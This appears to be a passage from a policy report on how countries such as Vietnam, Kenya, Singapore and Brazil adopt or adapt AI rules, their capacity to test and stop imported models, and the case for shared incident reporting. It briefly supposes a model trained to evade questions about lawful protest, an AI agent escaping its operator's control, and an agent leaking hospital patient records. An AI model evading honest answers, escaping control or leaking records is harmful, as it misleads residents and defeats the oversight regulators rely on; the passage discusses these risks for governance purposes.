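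A Kenyan county might use a Chinese open-weight model for a chatbot that answers residents' questions. If the developer trained the model to pass China's content test, a resident who asks how to organise a lawful protest may get an evasive answer, even if nobody in the county has read a TC260 standard. Basu warns that Chinese language models might censor such content wherever they run.

The county could find this problem by testing the chatbot and fix it by retraining the model. The county's rules would change more slowly, and only if officials acted. For example, officials might get used to the model's safety settings and ask for the same ones in their next tender. Blablová gives no example of this and says only that it might happen gradually.

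Experience with cyber policy suggests that countries can accept Chinese technology and training without adopting Chinese rules. China has exported 5G networks and facial recognition systems to Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe, often because they were cheaper and easier to install than Western ones. Yet Basu concludes from a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy that developing countries are unlikely to adopt the state-controlled model as a whole. Many are interested in China's emphasis on public order but also see value in human rights safeguards, and they choose from both. In Europe, Huawei runs the largest non-American digital skills programme, according to Blablová and colleagues, but the EU AI Act does not follow the Chinese model.

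Telecoms equipment is an imperfect comparison, though. Unlike a router, a model answers questions, including political ones, so it can reflect its developer's values. But a buyer can retrain an open-weight model, while a network usually stays dependent on its manufacturer for updates. This is also true of American models.

Basu's account fits the laws passed so far better than Blablová's, but those laws date from 2025, and cheap Chinese models have become much more capable since. A good test of the two accounts will come when governments such as Vietnam's and Kenya's decide which foreign safety assessments to accept. If ministries that rely on Chinese models began to accept Chinese test reports without checking how the tests were done, that would be strong evidence for Blablová's argument.

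### Whether adoption makes anyone safer

A law that resembles European rules requires companies to produce evidence about their systems, but a regulator still needs people who can judge that evidence. Critics whom Okolo and Raji cite worry that importing EU rules into countries with less capacity to enforce them will leave those countries with rules that don't suit them. The table shows what each country could do with an imported AI system today.

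| Country | Test a model | Refuse or stop a system | Respond to an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Mostly relies on providers and outside assessors | Yes: assessment before use, and suspension or recall | Yes: reports within 72 hours if urgent and serious |
| Kazakhstan | Owners assess their own systems | Only in some cases, for repeat offenders | Fines if AI causes harm |
| Singapore | Yes: a state institute and free tools | Only under other laws | Only under other laws |
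| Malaysia | No national institute; will host ASEAN's planned network | Only under other laws | Only under other laws |
| Kenya | A few people with practice from joint tests | Through licences, tenders and data protection law | Proposed institute would track incidents |
| Brazil | Small sandbox, with university help | Under sector rules, for example in medicine | No general AI law yet |

No country in the table is strong in all three columns. Singapore has the best tests but no general AI law that would let it act on a bad result. Vietnam has the widest powers, but its officials would depend heavily on what providers tell them. A partnership between the two would make sense, and Vietnamese experts have already taken part in Singapore's red-teaming work.

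Brazil is using a small sandbox to build capacity before a law passes. The data protection authority is supervising three companies until December 2026 while they test AI for agent security, railway management and medicine. A centre at the University of São Paulo is helping, though the authority found in its first report that the companies and the centre needed to communicate better. According to TozziniFreire, the medical company has been using a tool for assessments with health professionals. Three companies are very few for a country of Brazil's size, but the regulator's staff can follow real tests, which most of the Chinese and American courses for officials don't offer.

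None of this gives an adopting country much control over frontier risks. A Costa Rican co-chair told the UN session that in 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The co-chair argued that this concentration influences which risks people measure and which languages they test. It also limits what a country can achieve by refusing a model. Vietnam can order a hospital to stop using a dangerous open-weight model, but it can't stop the developer from releasing the model or people from downloading it.

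According to GDA, Brazilian officials and experts discuss the loss of human control over autonomous agents but put more emphasis on disinformation, discrimination, jobs and manipulated images of children. That is reasonable for a regulator in a country that mostly uses other people's models, because it can do something about those harms. But an agent that escapes its operator's control could still cause damage in Brazil, whoever built it. A country that can't test for this in advance needs at least to hear about it quickly and be able to switch the agent off.

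How quickly countries learn of AI incidents may be the easiest thing to improve. If an AI agent leaked patient records from a hospital in Hanoi, Vietnamese officials could learn of it within 72 hours and suspend the system. A hospital in Nairobi that used the same agent might hear nothing. The Costa Rican co-chair proposed work on compatible incident reports, comparable risk classes and multilingual testing before the next Global Dialogue in 2027. Shared incident reports would cost far less than a national testing laboratory, and a country could use them whether its law followed the EU's, Singapore's or no particular model.
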